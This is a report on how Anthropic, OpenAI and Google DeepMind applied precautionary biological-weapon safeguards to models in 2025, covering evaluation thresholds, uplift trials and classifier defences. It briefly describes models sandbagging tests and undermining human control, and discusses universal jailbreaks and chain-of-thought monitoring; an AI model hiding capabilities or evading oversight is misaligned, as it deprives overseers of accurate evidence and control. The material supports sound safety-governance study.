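# Precautionary safeguard activations by frontier AI developers in 2025

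## How developers' safety thresholds treated uncertainty before May 2025

A precautionary safeguard activation happens when an AI developer applies the protections it has reserved for a dangerous capability before it knows whether its new model has that capability. Three makers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, did this in 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each time, the developer was worried that the model might help people build weapons capable of mass casualties, especially biological ones. Anthropic went first, in May 2025, releasing Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because the company "could not rule out the need" for them.

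Developers use two kinds of safeguards. One limits what users can get out of a model, and includes training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering conversations and banning accounts. The other protects the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) from theft, because a thief with a copy can run the model without the developer's controls.

Each of the three companies was working from a policy it had already published, which tied particular safeguards to particular capabilities. The policies differed a good deal in how far they settled doubtful cases.

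### Conditional commitments

All three policies are based on if-then commitments. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release, or even further development, until they are. Its example is a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. In this example, a developer may deploy the model only if a determined person would reliably fail to get the advice, and may keep the model at all only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.

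The example needs both conditions because users can often bypass a model's refusals with a "jailbreak", a pattern of dialogue that defeats its training, and anyone who holds the weights may be able to undo the refusal training altogether.

Part of the appeal is political, because people who expect dangerous capabilities soon and people who expect them late or never can agree on the same commitment. Sceptics expect it to require little beyond running the tests. By September 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had announced plans to have one by the 2025 AI summit in France.

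These commitments depend on the developer being able to tell whether the "if" condition has been met. Developers can't responsibly run the most direct test, which would be to give determined novices the model, some money and basic equipment, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. They instead run substitutes, such as sets of questions on biology or chemistry, most of which are far easier than the real task. The Carnegie Endowment primer argues that because such tests mostly serve to show that a model is still reasonably far from the dangerous capability, a developer can leave a "buffer" and introduce safeguards when the tests suggest that the capability is near, without waiting until it is plainly there.

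### Rule-out and rule-in evaluations

A rule-out evaluation is meant to show that a model is below a threshold, while a rule-in evaluation is a harder test meant to show that a model has crossed it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, illustrates the difference with an invented multiple-choice exam on troubleshooting laboratory experiments, on which science undergraduates score 60%. If a model scores lower, the evaluators have strong evidence that it cannot give expert-level help, because picking an answer from a list is probably much easier than helping with a real experiment. A higher score is only minor evidence for the capability and a reason to test further.

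An easy capability test is informative only when a model fails it. The essay *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* calls this a "weird one-directionality" and describes how it can lead a company to commission one harder test after another, because each pass can be disputed. The UK AI Safety Institute had experts write biology questions that a web search could not answer, and the best models did as well as PhD students who spent an hour on each. But laboratory work takes more than the knowledge those questions tested. When the start-up FutureHouse tested whether models could repair failed laboratory protocols, they did much worse than PhD researchers, which was reassuring. If a later model passed that test too, a sceptic could still object that a layperson would not know what to ask, or would lack the manual skill to act on the answer.

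To settle the argument, a test would have to be nearly as difficult as the real task. The essay proposes a randomised trial in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half of them with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. Each would have $50,000 and about three months in a secure laboratory. Even then, people would dispute whether a 5% success rate was alarming or whether it took 50%. According to SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, a question-based benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to run again, while a proper trial with human participants costs millions. Researchers might manage one such trial a year, which is far too slow for a company with several releases in that time. Most tests are rule-out tests mainly because rule-in tests are expensive and slow, and because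 the most realistic rule-in test would involve making a weapon.

Rule-outs can also be wrong, because a low score is informative only if testers got the model's best performance. SecureBio treats most scores as lower bounds because a motivated user with better tools or additional training data may get more from the model, and because a model may recognise that it is being tested and hide what it can do ("sandbagging"). A mistaken rule-out could contribute to a catastrophe, which is far worse than the unnecessary safeguards that result from a false alarm.

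### The biological thresholds and their safeguards

By spring 2025 the three companies had set nearly the same threshold for biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a convergence on "non-expert uplift". Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it, and the concern is that a model could meaningfully reduce the expertise, resources or time that a low-skilled attacker needs.

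Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines its CBRN-3 threshold, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to "create/obtain and deploy CBRN weapons". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) has two thresholds in each area, High and Critical. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors, people with a basic relevant technical background, that enables them to "create known biological or chemical threats". It is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process with no human involved. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 2.0, 4 February 2025) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). A model reaches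 the CCL for these weapons, "CBRN uplift 1", when it could give an attacker with few resources significant help with scientific procedures that have both peaceful and harmful uses, making that attacker substantially more able to cause mass casualties.

The companies measure uplift against different fixed baselines. Anthropic compares the model with what a person could find online in 2023, OpenAI with the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind with using no generative AI at all. A company that instead compared each new model with its competitors' latest could find little uplift each time, even as the whole field grew more dangerous. Anthropic concedes that its comparison is hard to make in practice and that it is uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It keeps a confidential list of the capabilities that would worry it.

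A model at CBRN-3 needs the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, one tier above the ASL-2 protections that all Anthropic's models had carried until then. For deployment, the company must build several layers of defence and show through adversarial testing that attackers with realistic resources are highly unlikely to consistently extract seriously useful help. It must also find and close jailbreaks quickly. For security, it must protect the weights against criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not against states that specifically target it. Anthropic expects this security work to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees. Version 2.1 of the policy took effect on 31 March 2025 and version 2.2 on 14 May. Version 2.2 kept the biological threshold and the rule for doubtful cases, and changed only the insider clause, excluding all employees with access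 to the systems that process the weights and everyone working under state compulsion from the threats ASL-3 must protect against.

OpenAI could not release a model rated High until it had strong safeguards against misuse, and it had to apply matching security controls. It could argue that users could not elicit the harmful help, that monitoring would catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people had access. It had not yet worked out adequate safeguards for a Critical model, and it committed to halting development until it had. Google DeepMind had to write a safety case, a reasoned argument that it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and a corporate governance body had to approve it before general release. For security, it recommended only the second level of a scale devised by the research institute RAND, reasoning that the poorly resourced attackers in question were unlikely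 to be able to steal the weights.

Each company also allowed itself to do less if competitors did less. Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protections. OpenAI could do so only if it stayed more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's adoption of its whole framework might depend on what others adopted.

### When the tests settle nothing

If a new model scored 75% on a hypothetical laboratory exam, its developer could no longer use the exam to rule out a dangerous capability and would have no test to confirm one.

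Anthropic had the clearest rule for uncertainty. A model could stay at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) only if the company could show that it fell "sufficiently far below" the capability thresholds. Anthropic had to map the ways attackers might use the model and produce strong evidence from tests that it lacked the necessary skills. It also had to show that researchers with an attacker's resources could not get anything sufficiently useful out of a version without safety training, and to forecast how far scores might rise before the next full round of testing. If it could not make this case, Anthropic had to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", which meant applying ASL-3 and running a further assessment to confirm that the model did not need ASL-4. *Activating ASL3 Protections*, Anthropic's announcement accompanying Claude Opus 4, restates that the higher standard applies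 both to a model over the threshold and to one that the company has not yet found to be sufficiently far below it.

Anthropic's rule puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe. A simpler if-then rule lets a developer release a model on the old terms until somebody has shown that it is dangerous, whereas Anthropic's rule requires added safeguards when the company cannot rule out the danger. In a footnote, the company expected that there might be "a substantial period" in which its models were not demonstrably close to the threshold but it still could not rule out the risk to its own satisfaction.

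Anthropic's October 2024 policy revision put no number on "sufficiently far". The original 2023 policy had specified a sixfold buffer, which the company dropped because it considered the science of evaluations too immature to fix a precise figure. The same revision replaced a set of tests specified in advance with a general duty to make a case, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the case succeeded. The rule therefore settled who had to prove the point but left the amount of proof to the judgement of two people, which counts against any claim that it works automatically. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and *RSP Evaluations* summarises the new version as placing less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds.

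OpenAI would refer the same 75% to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. OpenAI's automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores set beforehand as signs that a model may have reached High or Critical capability. The group may clear a model that scores below these thresholds. If a model scores above them, the group can find that it has crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive" with outside evaluators, expert testers or laboratory studies. Its finding reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" and is a recommendation that the company's leadership may reject.

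OpenAI's framework sets no default for a deep dive that is also inconclusive, though it leans towards caution in places. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, can assume a conservative upper bound if it suspects the model of sandbagging, and begins work on safeguards once a model "appears likely to cross a capability threshold", before any formal finding. However, beginning work on a safeguard is a weaker duty than having to use it, and a reader of the framework in April 2025 could not have predicted from the text alone what OpenAI would do with a borderline model.

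Google DeepMind based its safety margin on the time between tests. Its "early warning evaluations" used an alert threshold low enough to identify a model that might reach a Critical Capability Level (CCL) before the next round. In a hypothetical case where a score of 90% corresponds to the danger level and scores have been rising 15 points between rounds, the alert threshold has to be 75% or lower. If progress sped up, the company could test more often or adjust the threshold to maintain what it calls its "safety buffer". Google DeepMind (2024) had described the same purpose when it launched the framework, which was to have notice before a model reached a CCL.

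An alert triggers an investigation. Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the critical capability level (CCL), consults experts if needed, and draws up a response plan, which governance bodies review and approve. The plan may put release or development on hold if no adequate safeguards are available, or may call for more testing if the model is still far from the CCL. The full process of safeguards and safety case applies to models "reaching a CCL". The margin therefore gave Google DeepMind time to investigate, but the company had no written equivalent of Anthropic's rule for a model that it had examined closely and still could not place above or below the threshold.

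### Misuse and misalignment

The biological thresholds all concern misuse, in which a person uses the model to cause harm. Misalignment is a model pursuing ends, or taking actions, that its developer and user did not intend. OpenAI similarly distinguishes a malicious user who exploits a model from a misaligned model that causes harm autonomously. Google DeepMind addresses a narrower danger, "deceptive alignment", in which an AI system purposefully undermines human control. All three policies covered both kinds of risk to some degree.

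| Policy | Thresholds with safeguards against misuse | Thresholds with safeguards against misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CBRN-3; CBRN-4 (substantial help to a state weapons programme) | AI R&D-4 (automating the work of an entry-level researcher); AI R&D-5 (dramatically faster AI progress) |
| OpenAI | High in biology and chemistry; High in cybersecurity, for external release | High in cybersecurity, for large-scale internal use |
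| Google DeepMind | CBRN uplift 1; two levels for cyberattack; two for machine-learning research | Instrumental Reasoning Levels 1 and 2 |

Anthropic's two AI research thresholds, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5, also required the company to protect model weights. At AI R&D-4, it had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them. It expected to need another at AI R&D-5. Anthropic had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, only a commitment to keep assessing them.

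OpenAI set its High threshold for AI self-improvement at a model as useful to each of its researchers as a capable mid-career engineer. Models that reached it required security controls but no measures specific to misalignment. The company expected that safeguards for Critical models would have to withstand both malicious people and misaligned models, but it had not specified those safeguards. It also listed "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long harmful sequence of actions without human direction, as a subject for research. One possible response to this ability was to require a report on misalignment safeguards when a model reached High or Critical in one of the main areas.

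Google DeepMind described its misalignment section as exploratory. A model reaches the section's first level when it has enough awareness of its situation, and enough stealth, that without further safeguards "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". This wording is unusual among the company's thresholds because it makes the inability to rule out a danger part of the threshold itself, which the company had not done for biological weapons. The remedy at this level is an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. For the second level, where such monitoring no longer suffices, Google DeepMind had only research under way.

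## Anthropic applies ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 were inconclusive on biological weapons risk. Tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company released in February 2025, had also produced mixed results, and Anthropic had kept that model at ASL-2.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the decision to prepare

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the report on testing published with the model, describes two trials in which people had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Outside participants scored an average of 24% without the model and 50% with it, while Anthropic employees averaged 27% and 57%. In both trials, the average score was about 2.1 times as high with the model.

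Anthropic had decided beforehand that an average score of 80% among participants using the model would indicate ASL-3 capability, and that an average under 50% would suggest they were getting several key steps wrong. One employee scored 91%, but nobody in either trial produced a convincing plan free of critical failures.

An automated virology test with 13 parts was no more decisive. Anthropic would treat a score below 50% as ruling out ASL-3 and a score above 80% as ruling it in. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7%, and the company acknowledged that the test could not settle the matter.

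In February, Anthropic still found the model "sufficiently far away" from the threshold, mainly because it kept making critical errors over the course of a task, which limited how much it could help in total. Anthropic reached that view after several rounds of argument between the Frontier Red Team, which runs the tests, and the Alignment Stress Testing team, which criticises the red team's report. Under the policy, a score in the middle zone did not in itself oblige the company to raise its safeguards, as long as it could make a case that the model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic added that there was a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3.

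After that launch, Anthropic decided to apply the ASL-3 protections to its next most advanced model whether or not it had found them necessary by then. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted the protections ready before they might be required and expected to need several attempts to get them right. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic tested the new filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws.

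Anthropic also had a commercial reason to hurry. If its next model turned out to need ASL-3, the company could not deploy it until the safeguards were ready, which could have delayed its best product. *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo's article for TIME, quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, as saying earlier that May, "We really don't want to impact customers." Claude was then bringing in more than $2 billion a year.

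Anthropic therefore began the engineering based on a forecast, which it drew from an earlier model's scores and the general pace of progress. By the time the results for Claude Opus 4 came in, they mattered mainly for determining whether Anthropic was free to leave the new safeguards off.

### The planning trial

During training, Anthropic tested several versions of both Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, including "helpful-only" versions that were not trained to refuse harmful requests. The company compiled the scores of every version it tested for the internal report that its leaders based their decision on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) mostly gives the scores of the final models.

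The test closest to the real concern was again a planning trial. Anthropic hired groups of 8 to 10 people through the contractors SepalAI and Mercor and gave them up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The others also had a Claude model without its safeguards, with research tools and an extended thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric of key steps.

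*Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, lists one human uplift trial by Anthropic and none by the other six, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The control group averaged 25% ± 13%. Participants with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42% ± 11%, an uplift of 1.70 times, and those with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63% ± 13%, an uplift of 2.53 times. Every participant, with or without a model, made critical failures.

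Anthropic judged these ratios against two thresholds it had already used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and 5 times or more would add significant risk. Claude Opus 4 passed by that standard, but Anthropic called the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

The thresholds came from an analysis of real attempts to build a weapon, which also take manual skill, materials and persistence. A written plan needs none of these, so a model that multiplies scores in the written trial by 2.5 may well help less in a laboratory. Anthropic used similar thresholds for the written trial anyway, to be conservative. It was also cautious in declining to clear a model whose result fell below the lower threshold.

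That second precaution is easy to defend, because the difference between 2.53 and 2.8 means little with groups this small. The ratio would have been 2.8 if the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, which would have required only one control participant to score 20 to 25 points lower.

The measured uplift also depended on the grading rubric. In February, Anthropic had put the uplift from Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 2.1 times. Deloitte then updated its rubric, which lowered the figure to 1.53. A change of rubric could therefore move a model's ratio by more than a quarter, and Claude Opus 4 was only a tenth below the threshold.

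### The uncertainty in the 2.53 ratio

Anthropic published no interval for the ratio and did not define the "±" figures in its account of the trial. They could be standard deviations (the spread of individual scores), standard errors (the uncertainty of each average) or the half-widths of 95% intervals. The intervals below are this report's calculations and cover all three readings.

A ratio of two averages is uncertain because both averages are. The usual approximation works with the logarithm of the ratio. If the averages are m₁ and m₀ and their standard errors are s₁ and s₀, then

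standard error of ln(m₁/m₀) ≈ √[(s₁/m₁)² + (s₀/m₀)²]

and multiplying this by 1.96 gives the half-width of a 95% interval on the logarithmic scale.

If ± 13% is a standard deviation and each group had 8 people, the standard error of each average is 13/√8, or 4.6 points. Divided by the group's average, that is 0.184 for the control group and 0.073 for the group with Claude Opus 4. The two combine to 0.198, and 1.96 times that is 0.388. Since e to the power 0.388 is 1.47, the interval runs from 2.53 ÷ 1.47 to 2.53 × 1.47, or 1.7 to 3.7.

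| Reading of the "±" figures | Claude Opus 4 (2.53 times) | Claude Sonnet 4 (1.70 times) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, 8 people per group | 1.7 to 3.7 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| Standard deviation, 10 people per group | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.4 |
| Half-width of a 95% interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Standard error | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

Every interval for Claude Opus 4 includes 2.8, so the trial did not show that the model was below that threshold. The approximation is rough for such small groups, and more exact methods would mostly widen the intervals.

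The Claude Sonnet 4 result is less favorable to Anthropic, because its interval excludes 2.8 only if the "±" figures are standard deviations. That is probably the most likely reading, but under the other two, the trial could not rule out Claude Sonnet 4 either.

A larger trial could have distinguished 2.53 from 2.8. If the figures are standard deviations, excluding 2.8 from the interval would take about 117 people in each group, more than ten times as many as Anthropic had. SecureBio estimates that trials with human participants already cost millions of dollars, so it's not surprising that nobody ran one that large before a product launch.

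### The other biological tests

Anthropic did not rely on the trial alone. Its other tests with published lines came out as follows.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Below 0.50 rules ASL-3 out; above 0.80 rules it in | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Long virology task 2 | Same lines | 0.635 | 0.720 |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Expert level on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
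| Image-based virology questions | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Laboratory-skills questions (four sets) | Human level on all four sets | Nearing human level on three | Human level on three |

In the virology tasks, which Anthropic developed with SecureBio, Deloitte and the contractor Signature Science, the model works on its own through a long process, designing a workflow and writing laboratory protocols. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.83 on the first task, above the line for ruling ASL-3 in. This was the best of five attempts, so a typical attempt would have scored lower, although a user could also try five times. Anthropic wrote only that the results on the two tasks raised its "level of concern". It treated the rule-in line as one consideration among several, and did not count crossing it on one task as crossing the capability threshold.

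Claude Sonnet 4 scored above the rule-out line on both tasks. Anthropic correctly wrote that it remained below the rule-in line, but the policy called for showing that a model is far enough below the threshold, and a score between the two lines doesn't show that.

The results on the knowledge questions were more reassuring. Deloitte staff wrote the 33 questions, and outside experts marked the answers by hand. Claude Opus 4 outperformed human experts on 17 of them, which was no improvement on earlier models and well below the threshold of 27. However, Anthropic had little faith in the marking. It had reported a score of 17 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, but 18 for the same model in May.

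In SecureBio's image-based test, a model judges several statements about a virology problem and gets credit only if it picks out all the correct ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten the expert average, so Anthropic considered the test saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between models. In February, Anthropic had also called the laboratory-skills questions from FutureHouse's LAB-Bench saturated and stopped counting them as a valid way to rule a model out. It included them in the ASL-3 tests again in May, and Claude Opus 4 fell short of human level only at interpreting figures.

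Deloitte's biosecurity staff also questioned Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 over three days, without a set threshold for passing. They noted "substantially increased risk" from Opus 4 at certain stages of acquiring a weapon, and some improvement in Sonnet 4 but not enough to increase harm. Both models still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several of Anthropic's outside testers reported that Opus 4 "performed qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before, and Anthropic repeated this when it explained its decision to apply ASL-3.

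All this evidence is about biology. Anthropic ran no chemical, radiological or nuclear tests of its own and relied on government bodies in Britain and the United States for those. It also withheld some thresholds and results as too sensitive to publish, so outsiders can't fully reconstruct its judgement. Anthropic was unsure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the world, and it used an unpublished probabilistic model for its best estimates. The research group Epoch AI and others have since criticised the tests.

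### The determination

The Frontier Red Team wrote up the results, the Alignment Stress Testing team criticised the report, and both documents went to the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive, who made the decision. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. It called its use of ASL-3 "a precautionary, provisional action" and said it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 had passed the threshold.

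Anthropic did not put its main effort into determining whether it could rule out ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. Its stated priorities were to rule out ASL-3 for Claude Sonnet 4 and ASL-4 for both models. These priorities made sense because Anthropic had already decided to use the stronger safeguards for Opus 4, but they also meant that it had less reason than usual to pursue the question when it said it "could not rule out" ASL-3 for that model.

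Anthropic based its assessment of Claude Sonnet 4 on the model's 1.70 times uplift, its smaller improvement in the virology tasks, and Deloitte's finding that it performed much like Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The trial used an earlier version of the model, which was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic planned more testing but did not expect it to change the result.

Anthropic also had to show that Claude Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, whose biological threshold concerns substantial help to a state weapons programme. Every model tested scored clearly below the rule-out threshold on four of six computational biology tasks. An outside expert who spent two days with Claude Opus 4 thought it unlikely to help specialists to a worrying degree. On a set of "creative biology" questions, it averaged 0.45, against 0.41 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. SecureBio's researchers expected human experts to score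 about 0.10, and Anthropic treated the result as only weak evidence. The case against ASL-4 rested mostly on how little the model had improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic could not make the same case against ASL-3, in large part because the improvement there was clear.

Anthropic's announcement described ASL-3 as both a choice and an obligation. Anthropic wrote that its policy "allows us to err on the side of caution" and use a higher standard than it was sure it needed, but it also repeated the policy's rule for doubtful cases, which required the higher standard. Both descriptions are accurate, because Anthropic chose ASL-3 before it had the results, and once it had them, its own rule required ASL-3 to release the model.

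Kaplan gave TIME the same reasoning. He told Perrigo that the company was "not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky", but that it wanted to "bias towards caution" if it could not rule out the model helping a novice terrorist make a far more destructive weapon. He said the company focused on biology because of the scale of the harm, since most other dangerous things a terrorist could do might kill 10 or 100 people, whereas COVID had killed millions.

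Kaplan said that someone could try to synthesise "something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu", and that Anthropic's modelling suggested "this might be possible". The published results don't support a claim that strong. People wrote much better plans with Claude Opus 4 than without it, but every plan written with it contained critical failures. Kaplan may have been relying on Anthropic's unpublished modelling, in which case nobody outside the company can check his claim.

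Perrigo also pointed out that the policy was voluntary. Anthropic judged its own compliance, and the only penalty for breaking the policy would have been damage to its reputation.

### What ASL-3 added

The new safeguards against misuse centre on Constitutional Classifiers, separate language models that check users' messages and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of harmful material. To train them, Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that classifies possible uses as prohibited, permissible but sensitive, or clearly harmless, and generated artificial examples of each. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the ASL-3 threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

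The ASL-3 deployment safeguards were meant to make "universal jailbreaks" rare and to detect them quickly, not to keep single facts from users. A universal jailbreak is a method that gets detailed, accurate answers to most questions in a field despite the safeguards. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that a novice attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Getting that many from a guarded model would probably require a universal jailbreak.

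Slower, more powerful classifiers scan past conversations for attacks that got through. Contractors monitor public forums and black markets for jailbreaks on offer. The bug bounty pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. By launch it had turned up one, and Anthropic paid the finder $25,000 and then patched the jailbreak. Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for an exemption from the classifiers, and Anthropic vets each applicant by hand.

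The best evidence that the classifiers work came from a public contest on an earlier version, which Anthropic had trained to block questions about chemical weapons. Of 339 people who got past it on the first question, four got past it on all eight, each taking an estimated 33 hours or more. Anthropic cautioned that the classifiers it deployed may be easier to beat, because they are smaller and it had aimed for fewer false alarms. In a simpler check, the company reran biology-related requests with the safeguards on, and they blocked every harmful answer Claude Opus 4 had given without them.

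Anthropic's policy required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model, which left the company some latitude in deciding what was enough. Anthropic took this to mean identifying the most likely routes to harm and putting significant obstacles in their way, and it acknowledged that a stricter reader might demand more. It said it could not set a numerical target because the risk of AI helping people to build such weapons "remains uncertain and not yet empirically established", the same uncertainty that had led it to apply ASL-3.

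Anthropic added more than 100 new security controls to protect the model's weights. Most are standard practice at careful companies. An employee who wants access to the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission then expires. Company computers run only approved software.

A less common measure limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large files, a thief would need a long time to copy them out, which gives security staff a better chance of noticing. Anthropic called this control preliminary, but expected the limits to eventually become tight enough that even someone with extensive access to its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights unnoticed.

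Anthropic widened the standard's exclusion of insiders only eight days before the launch. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's history of the policy (2026).

The burden of the safeguards looks modest from what has been published. Security and related work occupied 5.2% of employees, near the bottom of the 5–10% that Anthropic had expected. The classifiers added "moderate" computing costs, which the company did not quantify, and they sometimes block legitimate questions. Kaplan told Perrigo that this was partly why Anthropic kept the target narrow, leaving out biological weapons that could kill people but that it believed would not cause a pandemic. None of the new measures addresses misalignment, although the system card for Claude Opus 4 was Anthropic's first to include a detailed alignment assessment.

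### Whether Anthropic ever settled the question

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, it was still evaluating whether the model needed ASL-3. It wrote that it might "resume operating under ASL-2" if the older protections turned out to be sufficient. Kaplan told TIME the same thing.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published an answer. In August 2025 it released Claude Opus 4.1, a modest update, again under ASL-3 "as a precautionary measure". Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) explains that the update was not different enough from its predecessor to require new tests under the policy. Anthropic voluntarily ran automated tests, but no human trial or expert red-teaming. The new model scored 0.86 and 0.67 on the two virology tasks, again above the rule-in line on one and between the lines on the other, so the results were as inconclusive as in May.

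Anthropic corrected the original system card in September. The revised *System Card* (2025) lists no changes to the biological results and still states that the company had "not yet determined" the model's status.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (5 September 2025) still calls the decision precautionary. It also describes a small laboratory experiment from 2024 in which eight participants carried out basic biology procedures, some with Claude and others with only the internet. Claude made no measurable difference. All eight did surprisingly well, which weakens the common argument that novices would fail for lack of hands-on skill, whatever advice they had. Anthropic drew no firm conclusion about uplift and was helping to pay for a larger laboratory study, which could provide the kind of evidence that the May decision lacked.

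Anthropic also extended ASL-3 to other models. In early September, the Claude Opus 4 family was still the only one with the new classifiers. Anthropic had kept the Sonnet line at ASL-2 in May, but it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3 and did the same with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026.

By the time Claude Opus 4.5 came out in late 2025, the difficult judgement was whether a model needed ASL-4. The blogger thezvi, reviewing the system card in *Claude Opus 4.5*, called keeping that model at ASL-3 a "non-trivial decision" and noted that Anthropic was preparing for ASL-4 on CBRN weapons. Anthropic described ASL-3 safeguards as "appropriate" for the model and did not repeat its statement about Claude Opus 4 that it had yet to determine the model's status. This is closer to a finding than anything Anthropic had published about Claude Opus 4, but it concerns a more capable model and doesn't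 settle the earlier one's status.

Anthropic probably had little reason to determine afterward whether Claude Opus 4 had needed ASL-3. Proving that it hadn't would have taken a large, expensive trial, and would only have allowed the company to remove safeguards that its next model was likely to need anyway. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and its later conclusions take a different form. For Claude Opus 4.8, released later that year, the company concluded that the model did not advance beyond its most capable one and that catastrophic risks from deploying it "remain low given our current mitigations".

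## OpenAI and Google DeepMind make similar decisions in July and August 2025

Within eleven weeks of the release of Claude Opus 4, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each launched a model under safeguards for a biological capability that the company had not confirmed. Unlike Anthropic, neither company had a written rule for a model it could not place above or below its threshold. Both also saw warning signs in cybersecurity that year but did not move up to the higher tier in that area.

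### OpenAI's warning in June

OpenAI announced on 18 June, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), that it expected upcoming models to reach High capability in biology. Its reasoning model o3 was still below that threshold. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that he expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach it. He was worried about novices repeating what experts already know how to do, not yet about wholly new threats. He thought systems for catching misuse would need "near perfection", and that even one failure in 100,000 would be too many.

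OpenAI conceded that its capability assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how people build biological weapons. It was planning laboratory studies with novices on harmless stand-in tasks, but it did not intend to wait for the results before adding protections. It had already put early versions of the safeguards on o3 and used the experience to improve its filters and human review procedures. Anthropic had prepared similarly with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By the time OpenAI had to classify a borderline model, it had done much of the engineering, so adding safeguards as a precaution took less work than it would have a year earlier.

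### The biology tests of ChatGPT agent

On 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on its own computer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats the launch as High capability in biology and chemistry, while stating that the company lacks "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

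OpenAI's own question sets gave these results, some of them from a helpful-only version of the model.

| Test | Human baseline | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on five stages of creating a biological threat | None given | Above 20% at every stage, like o3 with browsing |
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions with images | Average of 40% | Above the baseline, but no higher than earlier models |
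| 108 open-ended questions on faulty laboratory protocols | Median expert 42%; expert consensus 54% | Best of the models tested, but below both baselines |
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge | 80th-percentile expert 63%; expert consensus 80% | Between the two baselines, like the other models |

Tacit knowledge is know-how that specialists learn in the lab or from each other and rarely write down. OpenAI had never published these questions, so the model could not look up the answers. Web access was a problem on other tests. OpenAI had earlier reported that o3 with browsing scored 43% on the protocol questions, one percentage point above the median expert, but lowered the figure after removing more cases in which the model might have found the answer online.

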